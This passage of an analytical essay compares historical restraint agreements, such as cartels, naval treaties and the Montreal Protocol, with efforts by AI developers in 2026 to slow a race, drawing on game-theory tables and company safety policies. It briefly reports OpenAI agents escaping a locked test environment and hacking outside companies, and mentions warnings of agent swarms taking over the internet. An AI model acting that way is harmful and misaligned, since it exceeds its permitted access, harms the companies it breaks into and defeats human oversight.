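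Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses three problems that self-regulation programs face. The worst polluters may join to look like everyone else (adverse selection). Members may make less effort once they have the program's good name (moral hazard). Companies that stay outside can free-ride, benefiting from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it.

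Operators of nuclear power plants faced similar problems, but their association could turn to a regulator. The association twice gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its assessment of a plant. The commission made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. The industry also had fewer companies, and regulation limited the competition between them.

Chemical companies later made their program stricter. The industry told the Duke Chronicle, in response to King and Lenox, that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had to follow a security program with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King writes in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve the program. He thinks effective programs need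 pressure from government or campaigners, impartial checks on compliance, and a way to revise the rules.

### Making it costly to stay outside

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans and destroy the ozone layer. A country that stayed out could have kept using cheap CFCs while still benefiting from other countries' efforts to protect the ozone layer. Factories could also have moved there to supply everyone else.

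The negotiators dealt with this by restricting trade. Members had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the agreement, unless those countries could show they were following its rules anyway. Later, members also had to stop selling CFCs to outsiders and stop buying products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators.

These rules could change a country's best choice. Suppose a country saves 4 a year by staying outside, but loses 10 times the share of its trade that the rules block. If members account for 20 percent of its trade, it loses 2 and stays outside, but at 60 percent it would lose 6, so it joins. The break-even point is 40 percent. Each country that joins makes staying outside more costly for the rest, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

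A coordination game can get stuck if nobody wants to go first. The protocol could therefore take effect only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. A government could ratify without the risk of holding back almost alone, and outsiders faced a large bloc from the start. The protocol took effect in January 1989.

Trade restrictions alone might have left poorer countries to choose between two bad outcomes. The protocol gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 richer members created a fund to pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every UN member had joined.

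The Montreal Protocol was easier to reach and keep than many agreements. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had come to support international limits before the signing and expected to sell substitutes. Once industries had switched, a country gained little by going back to CFCs.

Some producers cheated anyway. In 2018, scientists reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2010. Air samples from South Korea and Japan showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. The producers had gone undetected for several years, but none gained enough of an advantage to escape the response.

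### What the cases have in common

| Agreement | Parties | How others could detect cheating | Outsiders | Penalty | One-time gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway cartel | 3 to 5 railways | Poorly, since demand also moved prices | Lake shipping and new railways | Price wars | Some extra freight |
| Ban on liquor commercials | Most large distillers | At once | Brewers and winemakers | None | Small while networks refused commercials |
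| Naval limits | 5 countries | Easily for whole ships, poorly for tonnage | Other navies, most of them weaker | Rivals could build too | Small, since ships took years to build |
| Responsible Care | 130 to 160 companies | Mostly through members' own reports | Most chemical companies | Expulsion, never used | Lower costs in any year |
| Montreal Protocol | Eventually every country | Trade records and air samples | Few after the 1990s | Loss of trade | Small once substitutes existed |

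The number of parties does not explain which agreements lasted. The CFC agreement, which had the most members, has done best, while the railways could barely cooperate with three to five. In the formula for *n* firms, each additional firm makes restraint harder because a firm that cheats can take all the others' customers. A country that secretly made CFCs could not take much from the other members, so a large membership did little harm, and it made the trade restrictions more costly for outsiders.

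Easy detection was not enough either. Everyone could see Seagram's commercial, but the distillers had no way to penalize it and no longer much wanted to. The chemical association had a penalty but did not use it, and its members' reports gave it little basis for doing so. Agreements to hold back need members who can detect cheating and are willing to act on it, unless there is almost nothing to gain by cheating.

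Competition from firms outside the agreement broke it for the distillers, as it did for many cartels. The ozone negotiators planned for outsiders from the beginning. The accountant's agreement would also be vulnerable to outsiders if it covered only the firms in her town, because an automated firm elsewhere could serve her clients online.

No party in the five cases could have removed the others for good by cheating once. The naval powers came closest, but a country would have needed many extra ships and several years to gain a decisive lead. These cases are therefore weak evidence about contests in which a short lead can become permanent. In such contests, members would have to detect cheating before the lead grew too large, whereas the ozone agreement survived several years of undetected production.

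### When the law forbids restraint

An agreement between competitors can help them and hurt everyone else. Nearly all agreements between private companies to fix prices or divide markets are now illegal in the United States and the European Union. The price of graphite electrodes, which steelmakers use to melt scrap, rose by more than 50 percent in the United States during a cartel that lasted from 1992 to 1997. American and European authorities fined the producers more than $600 million.

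Companies can also agree to hold back on quality. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. The carmakers saved money by not competing, but people breathed more polluted air as a result.

Competition law can also block restraint that has a public purpose. American engineers once banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defense because the law assumes that competition serves the public. In 2015 the Dutch competition authority objected to a plan by supermarkets and poultry producers to replace the cheapest chicken with meat from chickens raised in better conditions. It estimated that the improvements were worth 82 cents a kilogram to consumers but would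 cost them €1.46.

King and Lenox note that competition rules often also restrict the penalties an industry can impose on members who break a collective agreement. A trade association may therefore be free to publish a code but unable to do much about a company that ignores it.

The accountant and her rivals would face the same obstacle, as would AI developers who proposed to slow down together. If the town's accounting firms agreed not to automate, clients would pay more than under competition, and a court might well find the agreement illegal even if its purpose was to save jobs. The firms would be safer asking the government to limit or tax automation, because American law generally lets competitors lobby together. A public rule would also bind firms that never agreed to it.

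They might merge instead. After Britain turned against cartels in 1956, ownership became more concentrated in the industries that had relied on them. The same happened in many American industries after 1890, when Congress banned price fixing but did not yet regulate mergers in detail. Like the monopolist in the automation example, a company that owned every accounting firm in the area would have more reason to keep staff. It could also raise its fees, with no rival left to undercut it.

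## AI companies that foresee a race and try to slow it

The leaders of the top AI companies have warned about their own work for years. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three kept building more capable systems, but by autumn 2026 they were saying publicly that the industry should slow down. If foresight lets competitors escape a race together, these leaders seem well placed to do it, because they are few and agree that the race is dangerous.

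### Can a few dozen leaders stop a race?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson thinks rivals could coordinate to slow a race if AI systems were aligned. He estimates that only dozens of people would have to agree, mainly those who run the American and Chinese governments and the top AI companies. Truthful AI advisers would warn these leaders before they lost control. Because the leaders would deal with one another repeatedly, each could punish a rival that broke an agreement. Governments could also regulate the companies, and AI could help with the bargaining. If all that failed, a leader could stay in a bunker while her AI delegates competed for her, then take charge of what they had won. Davidson guesses that everyone losing control despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as a few people seizing nearly all power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

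This is little comfort to anyone outside the group, because Davidson accepts that most people could lose their influence while the leaders kept theirs. He also tried to argue against his own view by imagining about 20 leading companies spread over several rival blocs, with hundreds of executives, officials and owners who would all have to agree. They would expect to waste the distant future rather than die, so their selfish reasons to act would be weak. Some would refuse mutually beneficial deals because they despised the other side. Davidson found this argument more convincing than he had expected, but he still thought power would be concentrated enough for leaders to coordinate.

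*Gradual Disempowerment* co-authors replied in the comments. One doubted that a few dozen people control states and large companies, since the person nominally in charge often serves the institution. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king no longer sets them or decides how to spend them. An AI that faithfully served a company might likewise put the company's interests above its chief executive's. Davidson asked why the executive would not notice and change the AI's goals.

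OpenAI's history gives the reply some support. In November 2023 its board used its legal power to dismiss Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had not dismissed him to slow the company down, but directors who wanted to do that would have faced the same pressure from employees and investors.

Another co-author thought leaders might give up control knowingly. A leader might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting her AI do whatever it wanted with her domain afterward. A truthful adviser could not talk her out of this, because she would have no false beliefs to correct. The co-author also pointed out that even leaders who want to cooperate have no obviously correct way to divide the gains. Disputes over shares ended the naval limits of the 1930s and many cartels.

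A third objection was that political leaders already choose bad advisers. Davidson partly agreed. He thought AI advisers would probably give enough warning of death, but perhaps not of a future that was merely much worse than it could have been. His argument is therefore most persuasive for dangers that would soon hit the leaders themselves.

### Does racing pay whatever rivals do?

Davidson calls the race a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that a single round has that structure. A developer that accelerates gains a decisive lead if its rivals hold back, and avoids becoming obsolete if they accelerate. So each accelerates, even though all would prefer joint restraint because a catastrophe would hit the winner too. The November 2026 revision describes these as informal arguments. It also cites a model in which the race is a prisoner's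 dilemma only for some payoffs, and two researchers who think it is really a problem of trust.

Some invented numbers show what the argument requires. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100, which they split equally if they do the same thing. A developer that races alone gets a larger share. Racing also brings a risk of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. One developer's expected payoffs are:

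| Lone racer's share | Risk if one races / both race | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% / 15% | 50 | 72 | 18 | 42.5 |
| 80% | 40% / 60% | 50 | 48 | 12 | 20 |
| 55% | 10% / 15% | 50 | 49.5 | 40.5 | 42.5 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, and the other two are coordination games, in which joint restraint is an equilibrium. Racing is a company's best choice whatever its rivals do only when the lead is valuable and the danger is modest.

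This is a problem for Dasdan, who needs leads to last to explain why developers race, but to be fragile to explain why even the front-runner should want a truce. He cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which came close to the best American models in early 2025, as evidence that leads are fragile. But if rivals can catch up that fast, a developer also gains less by racing alone, as in the third row. The two claims fit together better if leads are short today but become permanent once AI can improve itself, as many developers fear.

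Developers' beliefs about the risk matter as much as the payoffs. With an 80 percent share at stake, a developer will race alone if it puts the risk of doing so below 37.5 percent. Suppose one developer thinks the risk is 40 percent and its rival thinks it is 5 percent. The rival will race whatever the worried developer does, so the worried developer does better by racing too. The least worried developer can therefore lead the others to race, and better evidence about the danger could change their decisions more than a promise would.

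Dasdan also works out when repeated dealing can sustain restraint. Let *G* be what a developer gains by cheating for one period, and *v* what it loses in each later period if the agreement collapses. Let *ψ* be the chance that others detect the cheating. With *d* again standing for the weight on the next period, restraint can last if

(1 − *d*)*G* ≤ *dψv*.

Suppose a developer gains three times as much by cheating as it loses in a period of open racing. With a discount factor *d* of 0.9, it will keep the agreement if others have at least a one-in-three chance of catching it cheating. With a *d* of 0.8, the chance must be at least three in four, and below 0.75 even certain detection is not enough. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, and detection would not help if cheating gave a developer a permanent lead.

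### Promises that depend on rivals

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be verifiable and include every key developer. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company paused. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company that July.

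Amodei still thinks 2023 was too early for a slowdown. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of capable ones, and compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Waiting for better models to study makes a slowdown more useful but leaves less time to arrange one.

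Companies instead wrote policies that said when they would stop on their own. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. In May 2024, sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised at a summit in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep within limits they would set themselves. Several company policies, however, say that restraint may depend on what rivals do:

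| Policy | When restraint may loosen or lapse | What the company would still do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1 (September 2023) | A reckless actor, such as a rogue state, is about to cause a global catastrophe | Treat the change as an emergency response |
| Anthropic, version 2 (October 2024) | Another developer reaches, or is about to reach, a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
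| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | Not specified |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, version 3 (February 2026) | Anthropic is not leading the race, or does not consider the risk of catastrophe significant | Publish regular reports on risk |

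A company can use a conditional promise in a coordination game to assure rivals that it will match their restraint. But these clauses let a company follow a careless rival and do little to deter one. A single careless developer could release all the others from their promises. If five developers each independently have a 90 percent chance of keeping their safeguards, the chance that all five keep them is 59 percent. With ten developers, it is 35 percent.

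Under version 3 of its policy, Anthropic promises to wait only if it has a clear lead. This promise is easier to keep than the original one, because a company that is well ahead is less likely to fall behind by waiting. But if several companies are level, promises of this kind bind none of them, and restraint would be most useful in a close race. OpenAI's 2018 charter instead covered the case where another project was ahead. OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to human-level AI first, and to help it instead. It has never invoked that promise.

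California gave AI companies' safety policies some legal force in 2025. The law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company may still rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

### The calls of 2026

By mid-2026 AI was doing much of the work of building AI. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average between 2021 and 2025. It warned that AI might eventually design its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. On June 4, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped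 a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies.

A week later, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, including Amodei's (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). The signatories wanted the US government to help build tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the proposal as a company, in a statement that placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future" (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

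Amodei went further on September 12, writing that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that a swarm of agents like OpenAI's but more capable might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek an understanding with China. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what other companies did. Amodei noted that the second would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.

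Altman, Musk and Hassabis all wrote that day that they agreed a slower pace was needed, according to Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. The four biggest developers took nine hours to endorse the idea, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. That speed supports Davidson's view that a small group can reach agreement quickly. But endorsing a slower pace required no sacrifice, since none of them had yet agreed to a limit or to a way of sharing the burden.

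On November 30 Amodei outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. It would also make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and let the government block dangerous training or releases.

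### How much a waiting period would slow things down

Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. It also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). The 14-day wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

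A waiting period doesn't stop research, because the company can go on using its previous model. Suppose the next model takes 180 days of work with the old model's help, and the new model doubles the pace:

| Wait | Days to build the next model | Most steps of self-improvement in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | No limit |
| 14 days | 97 | 26 |
| 60 days | 120 | 6 |
| 90 days | 135 | 4 |

The 14-day wait adds only a week here. The last column matters more if progress speeds up. When each model helps to build the next, the chain can add at most one model per waiting period, however fast the research becomes. A wait of 60 to 90 days would leave people some time between steps even if AI could do the work in an afternoon, whereas 14 days would still allow 26 steps a year.

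In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) says he thinks Anthropic's offer to slow down is hopelessly small. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing to 50. After reading the details, he changed the 50 to 85. If, as he optimistically supposes, six more generations of models separate the start of self-improvement from AI of extreme capability, waiting 14 days for each would add at most 12 weeks.

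These delays may also be small compared with the acceleration that prompted them, which Amodei attributes mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. If progress had become twice as fast, for example, a year that included a complete six-week halt would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the earlier rate. Anthropic's delay is less than a complete halt, since it applies to one stage of one model.

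The companies also kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol about a week later. These releases were consistent with Amodei's proposals, which never included stopping releases or training. But by early December, the only definite limits on speed were two that Anthropic had imposed on itself and could withdraw. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on news of these limits, which suggests that investors thought the delay would cost the company little, or expected rules that would slow rivals as well.

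### What should a limit measure?

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made their own proposal on November 30. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* describes it as a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

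Such limits need a number that rivals can compare. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and it tends to fall as developers train models with more computing power and better methods.

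A developer could get around a limit on perplexity by making a model worse at predicting the test text without making it less useful. It could also use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by having it try tasks and rewarding it for success, and can make it more capable without improving its perplexity. Similarly, when the Washington treaty limited battleships, navies built cruisers instead.

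Any choice of measure will also favor some companies. Developers that agree on limits in principle could therefore still fall out over the terms.

### Who would enforce the rules?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). He meant that the companies were seeking rules that would serve themselves. A limit on the pace of AI development could serve whichever companies are ahead when it starts, because it would make them harder to overtake. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." It makes sense to offer that assurance to companies whose agreement he needs, but a critic would also look for such a promise as evidence of a cartel.

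The charge doesn't show that the rules would be bad. A required wait before using a much stronger model would mainly affect the few companies able to build one, with little effect on small firms. Testing and auditing requirements are more likely to protect incumbents, since a large company can spread their cost over more sales. Legislators could reduce that problem by applying these requirements only above a certain scale.

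Critics on the other side object that Amodei's plan leaves too much to the companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. He thinks Amodei's concern and self-interest can't be aligned, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Amodei had compared evaluators inside AI companies to supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties.

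Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei writes that a White House accord on superintelligence called for similar steps across the industry. Evaluators a company invites in can report what they find, but they cannot fine the company or stop a training run.

Congress could set the penalties, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal legislation has largely stalled. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and may pass a bill, which Trump could veto. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says the plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. On December 7, Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic staff had turned his outline into draft legislative text after some congressional offices asked for it. He said they had gone beyond their task and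 that he had not read the result, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). This is unlikely to quiet complaints about regulatory capture.

### Developers outside the agreement

The four companies that endorsed a slower pace in September are all American or American-owned. The best Chinese models trail theirs by some months, which limits how long the four could slow down alone. If their lead were six months and they moved at half speed while Chinese developers kept their present pace, the lead would be gone in a year. It could last longer if Chinese developers make part of their progress by learning from the four companies' models and papers, since they would then have less to copy.

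Amodei would protect America's lead by keeping its export controls on advanced chips while talking to China about safety. The controls would slow Chinese developers with or without an agreement. They may also make an agreement harder to reach, because China would be promising to hold back while it was behind, as Japan did when it accepted a smaller navy. The two governments have so far taken steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which would help them exchange warnings but would not limit research.

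Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, raise a separate problem because once a developer has published one, nobody can recall it or make its users wait before using it for AI research. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign an open letter supporting such models in the summer of 2026. The company said that it had never advocated a ban, but it called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. An agreement among the leading developers would need to cover any open developer that caught up with them, but not those that stayed well behind.

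Outsiders could observe some kinds of cheating more easily than others. Dasdan rates AI as harder to verify than nuclear weapons, because developers can copy software instantly and hide what they train. But he accepts that the largest training runs need specialized chips and data centers, which are partly visible. A limit on computing power would therefore be easier to check than Anthropic's 14-day wait, which someone could verify only by knowing which model the company's researchers were using at a given time.

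### Could AI help rivals reach a deal?

AI systems might do some of this checking. An AI inspector could read a developer's code and training records and report only whether the developer had kept the agreement. Developers could then prove that they had complied without revealing secrets that would help rivals catch up.

Davidson raised an objection to his own position. If one country wants its AI to inspect another country's AI, the second country will refuse, because the inspector might send secrets home and the second country can't rule this out without inspecting it first. The two countries could build an inspector together and examine it before either let it in. They would still need to know that the computers it ran on weren't giving it false records, so people would have to check some of the hardware themselves.

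AI could also help with negotiation, by searching for terms that several governments would accept or by estimating what each stands to lose. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends building and testing tools for deal-making now, so that they are widely used before AI begins to accelerate research dramatically. People would still have to decide whether to accept a deal, and they would think no faster than they do now. The paper compares a tenfold acceleration of technological progress to everyone being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

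The conference that produced the Washington naval treaty lasted about twelve weeks. If technology advanced ten times faster than it does now, twelve weeks would bring more than two years' worth of progress at today's pace, and a limit that seemed strict when talks began might be obsolete before it took effect. Negotiators would do better to agree early on who may inspect what and how to revise the limits, and to set the exact numbers later.
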